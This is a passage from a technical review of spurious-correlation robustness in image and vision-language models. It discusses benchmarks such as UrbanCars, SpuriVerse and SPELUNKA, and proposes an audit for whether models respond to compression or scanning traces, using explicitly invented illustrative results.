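One test was to classify hair color in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is much rarer among men. Another used UrbanCars, which has misleading backgrounds and objects. The measure was worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the combination of label and cues where it does worst.

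| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Rank correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change when only model size increases | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

Larger models were better at ordinary recognition but no more robust on UrbanCars. They did 4.2 points worse there on average, but this doesn't show that size reduces robustness, because larger models did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, and many of the comparisons involved the same models.

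ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83.0% and 85.0% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars. Random guessing between the two types of car would give 50%, so the first model was relying on the misleading cues.

The evidence that data curation improves robustness is weaker than Sarridis and colleagues suggest. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a carefully selected collection, averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. The paper attributes the whole gap to curation, but the models trained on the two collections also differed. The filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B, which are similar in size, both averaged 62.0%. Among collections of 400 million images, the curated MetaCLIP set did worse than the loosely filtered LAION set (47.5% against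 60.3%). Greater robustness was more consistently associated with more data than with curation.

Higher input resolution raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by an average of 3.4 points in matched comparisons. It may not help with camera or compression traces, because larger inputs also preserve more of the fine detail that contains them.

### SpuriVerse

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models that answer questions about images in words. The researchers started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o itself judged that a misleading cue could explain 1,717 of the errors, and human reviewers agreed for 194. For each of those 194, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected cue and ten without. They kept the 124 cases where the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in at least one of three models.

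All the cues are visible in the image, such as ski poles that lead a model to describe a walking person as skiing, and none concerns the camera or the file.

The abstract of the first version gave 37.1% as the best accuracy on the 124 original questions, but its results table gave 37.9% for two models. In the published version, Yang and colleagues revised the best score to 35.0%, still below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose questions that GPT-4o had already failed, and other models tend to make similar mistakes. On the generated images with the cue, OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score, 50.5%, compared with its 83.7% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

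With only ten images in each group, some cases would pass the 30-point test by chance. If a model were right half the time with or without the cue, it would show a drop that large in about 13% of cases. With three independent models, at least one would show one in about 34% of cases. Yang and colleagues kept 124 of the 194 cases, or 64%, so most of the effects are probably real, but the list may include some false positives.

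Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated examples raised its accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on types of cue it had not been trained on. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to ignore misleading cues in general. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%.

Part of the gain may simply come from the model choosing option B more often. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* that B is correct in more than 60% of SpuriVerse questions, so a model fine-tuned on these questions could gain a lot this way. Choosing B more often would also hurt its performance on ordinary questions.

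Ye and colleagues shuffled the options before testing their own system, in which a language model never receives the image and can only send short factual questions to a separate vision model. The system scored 53.8%, compared with 37.5% for the same vision model answering directly. They used 1,200 questions, so most must have been about generated images, and the scores are not comparable with the 35.0% on the original questions. The design might also limit the effect of metadata, since a short answer such as "two cups" contains little information about compression, but it would not help if compression changed the vision model's count.

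*Causal-HalBench* (2025), which changes the context of objects in images, reports that newer models can be more susceptible to visible cues than older ones.

### SPELUNKA

These tests start from cues or errors that somebody has identified. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, search for unexpected associations in image retrieval. Their method uses one model to write a caption for every picture in a collection and another to extract the things each caption mentions, such as a tie or a smile. It then ranks the pictures by how well they match a query and computes, for each attribute e,

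Δ(e) = share of top-ranked pictures with e − share of all pictures with e.

Smiling faces were over-represented in one model's results when a set of portraits was searched for "good". The direction of the bias also tended to hold in other images. For the query "person", 14 of the 15 associations that could be compared had the same direction in a second portrait collection. Across four collections, the attributes found with SPELUNKA predicted which images would rank near the top, with an average AUC of 0.93.

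The captions contain mistakes, but Parent and colleagues argue that these don't change the direction of a bias. Suppose the captioning model mentions e in a share α of the pictures that contain it and a share β of those that don't. If e is truly present in a share p of the pictures, the captions mention it in β + (α − β)p of them. Subtracting the value for all pictures from the value for the top-ranked ones gives

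Δ_observed = (α − β) × Δ_true.

The sign is right whenever α is larger than β.

This derivation assumes that the captioning model is equally reliable for top-ranked pictures and the rest. Suppose half the photographs in a collection are blurry, and half of both the sharp and the blurry ones show a smile. The captions mention 90% of the smiles in sharp photographs but only 60% in blurry ones. If the retrieval model ranks the sharp photographs first, the captions will mention a smile in 45% of the top-ranked pictures and 37.5% of the whole collection. Smiling will seem over-represented by 7.5 points although the model responded only to sharpness, so a camera trace could appear in the results as a visible attribute.

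SPELUNKA detected a planted preference for grayscale pictures, but people can see and describe grayscale. Captions rarely mention the JPEG setting or the camera model. The comparison of shares would still work for these properties if researchers replaced the captions with metadata labels and used a collection in which metadata and subject are unrelated.

### From a compression trace to an answer

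No published study appears to have followed a camera or compression trace from a multimodal model's encoder to its answers. Stojnić and colleagues call the effect of metadata sensitivity on downstream tasks an open question.

Several studies show that processing an image can change a model's answer. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 167 of 170 questions about diagrams exactly right. After JPEG compression at quality 30, it got 153 right, as 15 right answers became wrong and one wrong answer became right. At quality 10, which discards more detail, it got 160 right. Three other models showed no significant change at either setting. These drops could come from lost detail, and they don't show that the model associates compression with a particular answer.

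*Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) describes how JPEG compression caused an error in a model that uses software tools to examine visual illusions. Chroma subsampling in JPEG files can slightly change a region's average color. The color tool therefore returned different codes for two regions that were identical before compression, and the model concluded that their colors differed. Because compression distorted the measurement, the error could occur even if the model had not learned a shortcut.

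The style of an image can also affect a model's answers when the content stays the same. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gave models written evidence as pictures of text. Making all the text red or the whole background yellow changed the answers only slightly, while highlighting the words with the answer had a much larger effect. All of these changes are visible, so the small effect of the red text and yellow background is weak evidence about the effect of compression.

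The evidence on medical vision-language models is no better. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) reports that its correction raised BiomedCLIP's worst-group accuracy on chest X-rays from COVID-19 datasets by more than 20% over recent methods. This suggests the model had been relying on misleading cues, but doesn't show that the scanner or hospital was one of them.

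### An audit for mixed sources

An audit can test for the missing link by separating the source of an image from its content. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) does something similar for visible backgrounds, sorting images into four groups by whether an object is present and whether its usual background is present.

Suppose auditors want to know whether a model treats scans and screenshots differently. They create 200 charts and 200 tables and ask the same question about each: "Is the highest value above 100?" The answer is "yes" for half of the charts and half of the tables. They take a screenshot of every item, then print and scan it, which gives 200 images in each cell:

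| | Screenshot | Scan |
|---|---|---|
| Chart | 200 | 200 |
| Table | 200 | 200 |

They make a second copy of all 800 images, with the same dimensions and JPEG settings for every copy. The dimensions are smaller than those of any original, so the software shrinks every image rather than enlarging those from one source.

The auditors next probe for the source at each stage. To make sure the probe doesn't depend on content, they train it on charts and test it on tables, then do the reverse. They also keep the scan and screenshot of each item on the same side of any split. The results below are invented, and chance accuracy is 50%.

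| Stage | Originals | Common format |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | 95% | 62% |
| Connector output | 94% | 60% |
| Language model, image positions | 93% | 60% |
| State that produces the answer | 80% | 54% |

The common format has weakened the trace without removing it, which is plausible because paper grain can survive recompression. The auditors then compare the answers:

| | Scans, original | Screenshots, original | Scans, common | Screenshots, common |
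|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" when the right answer is no | 30% | 12% | 20% | 19% |
| "Yes" when the right answer is yes | 88% | 72% | 82% | 81% |
| Accuracy | 79% | 80% | 81% | 81% |

Accuracy differs little by source, but the model answers "yes" more often for scans than for other images, by 18 points when the correct answer is no and by 16 points when it is yes. When all images are in the common format, both gaps shrink to 1 point. If the scans were simply harder to make out, the model would make more mistakes of both kinds on them, but it wrongly answers "no" less often.

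Three controls would make this result more convincing:

- Ask about the unchanged images twice. In *Seeing vs. Counting*, a repeat of the test with identical images gave 170 right answers instead of 167.
- Resize and save the images again without making the sources more alike. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) attributes 65.5% of the severe accuracy losses on one benchmark, and all of them on another, to a group of changes that includes resizing, rotation and other distortions. Resizing might therefore change the answers by itself.
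- Give the screenshots the resolution and compression of the scans, and the reverse. If the extra "yes" answers follow the format, the format is the cause. If they stay with the scans, the model may be responding to paper grain or slight tilting.

If the gap between scans and screenshots had persisted in the common format, the result would have been harder to interpret. The probes could still recover the source from those copies, so the model could have used the source too. Only retraining could show that an effect of format came from a correlation in the training data.

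### When a source and a content type never occur apart

Some cells of the grid may be empty. X-rays come from medical archives, for example, and a training collection may contain no screenshots of them. Suppose the share of "yes" answers is

m + a·S + b·C,

where S is 1 for the medical archive and 0 for screenshots, and C is 1 for X-rays and 0 for web pages. If every X-ray comes from the archive and every archive image is an X-ray, S and C are always equal, and the data reveal only the sum a + b. A difference of 18 points could come entirely from the source, entirely from the content, or from any mixture of the two. Collecting more images of the same two kinds doesn't help, and neither does adjusting for content in a regression.

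The best remedy is to create the missing combination of content and format. Auditors can open an X-ray in a viewer and take a screenshot, or convert a web page to the archive's resolution, bit depth and compression. The new images won't match the natural source in every respect, but they change the format while keeping the content the same.

Auditors can estimate the effect of the source for one type of content by filling one empty cell. For example, if they have archive X-rays and screenshots of web pages, they can add screenshots of X-rays and compare X-rays from both sources. They would have to assume that the effect is the same for web pages, which they could test only by filling the fourth cell with web pages from the archive.

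If auditors can't create new combinations of source and content, they can look for variation within a source. An archive may contain X-rays from several scanners or files saved at different compression levels, and comparing these can show whether the model responds to some of the archive's traces. This comparison can't isolate the effect of a trace that every image in the archive shares, so for those traces auditors can report only the combined effect of source and content.
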